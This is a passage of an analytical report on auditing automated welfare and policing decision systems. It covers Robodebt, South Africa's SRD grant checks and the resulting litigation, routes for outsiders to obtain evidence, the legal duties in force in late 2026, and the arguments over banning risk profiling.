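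The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings on social security. Both measures would use fairly few resources to turn individual appeals into a warning of wider problems. The commission also recommended giving independent experts access to the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit them.

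### South Africa: income that was not income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant supports adults aged 18 to 59 who have too little money to live on. It paid R350 a month at first and has paid R370 since 2024. The agency that runs the grant checked applicants against tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and Home Affairs databases, and asked banks how much money had entered the applicants' accounts. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and if the database and bank checks disagreed, the agency used the bank's result.

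The bank check treated every deposit as income. The limit was R624 a month, so someone who borrowed R700, or received it on behalf of a relative, would fail. Database records could be out of date, so a person who had lost a job might still appear to have one.

In October 2021 the research unit SALDRU estimated that the system was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. This is a rough projection based on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new rules took effect in April 2022. Those rules introduced new checks but also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the checks cannot account for the whole fall. A separate lawsuit soon led the government to raise the limit to R624.

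The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. They submitted sworn statements from people the checks had excluded, and the government did not rebut them. The High Court ruled in January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge agreed that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, but found the online-only process, the database checks and the bank check unreasonable. He concluded that their purpose was to keep eligible people out and save money.

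The government pointed out that the grant had never exceeded its budget. Twala replied that the grant had stayed within budget because the checks excluded people who qualified. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had too little to live on, but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

The court ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The appeal court had still not ruled three months later, when about eight million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

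The government's lawyers argued that only an online system could handle 15 million people a month, and that a court order changing the checks would stop payments while officials redesigned the programme. They also said the wider changes would cost R93–109 billion. Cost is a serious argument against a larger grant, but it does not justify refusing someone because of a false record. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) reports that the Treasury has pressed the agency to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

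### How outsiders get evidence

Leaked or exposed data, such as the PredPol predictions, can show what a system did, and the agency has no chance to edit the data first. But outsiders have only what the files contain, and the PredPol files did not show where police had gone. Leaks may also contain personal information that an auditor cannot lawfully keep or publish.

Records requests are cheap and can reveal how officials designed a system. Denmark's welfare agency gave Amnesty redacted documents about its fraud models. The documents showed that one model was designed to detect unusual living arrangements among people who claimed to be single, and another to score people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The agency refused to share its code and data or to take part in a joint audit. It said it held no demographic data and overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Amnesty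 could therefore identify inputs that might disadvantage migrants, but could not calculate error rates. The Danish authorities dispute some of Amnesty's findings.

Requests can also take too long to help. Justin Warren asked for 12 Robodebt documents in 2017, and a tribunal ordered the release of only one in December 2022, according to The New Daily's *Tribunal rules robodebt documents must be kept under wraps* (2022). The scheme had ended three years earlier. Requests for monthly counts of decisions, appeals and reversals by district may work better, because these counts are of little use to fraudsters. The requester should also ask the agency to stop deleting old scores.

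Courts and public inquiries can compel disclosure. The Robodebt commission issued 180 notices to produce and received more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An ordinary lawsuit usually yields much less, and someone has to pay for it and wait years. In the SyRI case the government never disclosed the risk model, though that secrecy helped the claimants win.

The best way to measure clustered harm is usually to run the auditor's code on the agency's own machines. The auditor writes a program, and the agency runs it on the full records and releases only the totals. The auditor can then calculate error rates for small areas and groups without receiving anyone's file. Reporters tested Amsterdam's Smart Check remotely in a similar way.

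The agency controls the data and can withdraw its cooperation. It could leave out cases that reflect badly on it, or a mislabelled column could spoil the results without the auditor noticing. To reduce these risks, the auditor can publish the code beforehand, compare the number of records with official statistics and have an independent observer watch the code being run.

### What the law required in December 2026

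The EU's AI Act treats many systems that decide on public benefits or assist the police as high-risk. Public bodies that use them will have to identify the groups affected, assess the risks and explain how people can complain. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as Ragnedda and Ruiu note. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, though public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in use, unless they change those systems significantly. The Act only encourages agencies to involve affected people, and it may not cover the simplest rule-based systems.

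In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. But the duty does not specify which test to run or how large a gap is acceptable, so an agency can meet it with a fairly weak assessment.

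US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction on disparate impact, the legal doctrine against indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing the doctrine a low priority and to begin removing it from their rules. That December the Justice Department dropped the doctrine from its civil rights rules for organisations it funds, which include many police departments.

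Individuals cannot enforce those rules themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they have no right to sue under them. They can still sue over intentional discrimination, and housing law and some state laws allow claims based on disparate impact. An audit that finds a large racial disparity in a police system may now lead to no federal action unless it also finds evidence of intent.

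### Testing risk profiles or banning them

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that audits cannot make risk profiling acceptable in policing, migration or social security, and calls for a ban in all three. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a rule, whether with machine learning or a simple points system.

Amnesty argues that nobody can observe a person's risk of fraud, so developers have to predict a substitute, such as past findings of fraud, which depend on whom officials investigated. It also objects that a profile singles people out because they resemble past offenders rather than because of anything they have done, a moral objection that better data would not answer. Amnesty also found very little published evidence that these systems work.

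Agencies reply that profiling makes decisions more consistent and directs scarce staff to the cases that matter. Some auditors add that officials are biased too, and that a model is easier to test and correct than an official's judgment. The Dutch student grant case is evidence that officials are biased, since most of the disparity arose when staff chose whom to visit. The evidence that agencies can correct a model is weaker, because Amsterdam tried and its pilot produced new disparities.

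Courts have not settled when public-service algorithms are unlawful. The Hague District Court said that risk profiles do not always breach the right to private life. Gaffley, a legal scholar, likewise argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring.

Comparing models only with officials leaves out random selection, which Amnesty's ban would still allow. In Rotterdam, about 21% of random checks and perhaps 32% of checks chosen by the model found someone who had broken a rule. At those rates, finding 100 such people would take roughly 475 random checks, including 375 on innocent people, or 315 checks chosen by the model, including 215 on innocent people.

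But random checks spread that burden evenly. If the model flags innocent members of a group at more than about 1.75 times the average rate, they would be less likely to be investigated under random checks, even though more people would be investigated overall. Whether a model is better thus depends partly on how much extra intrusion most people should accept to protect a smaller group. It also depends on how intrusive the check is, because asking more people for one document is easier to justify than searching more people's homes.

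A ban on prediction would not prevent every disaster of this kind. Robodebt's false debts came from bad arithmetic, and South Africa's bank check misread deposits. Neither involved predicting who would commit fraud. Fixed rules like these would still need audits, which should examine their purpose as well as their errors. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose asking who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. Asking the last question in South Africa would have exposed an appeals process in which people could not submit the evidence that would have proved the computer wrong.
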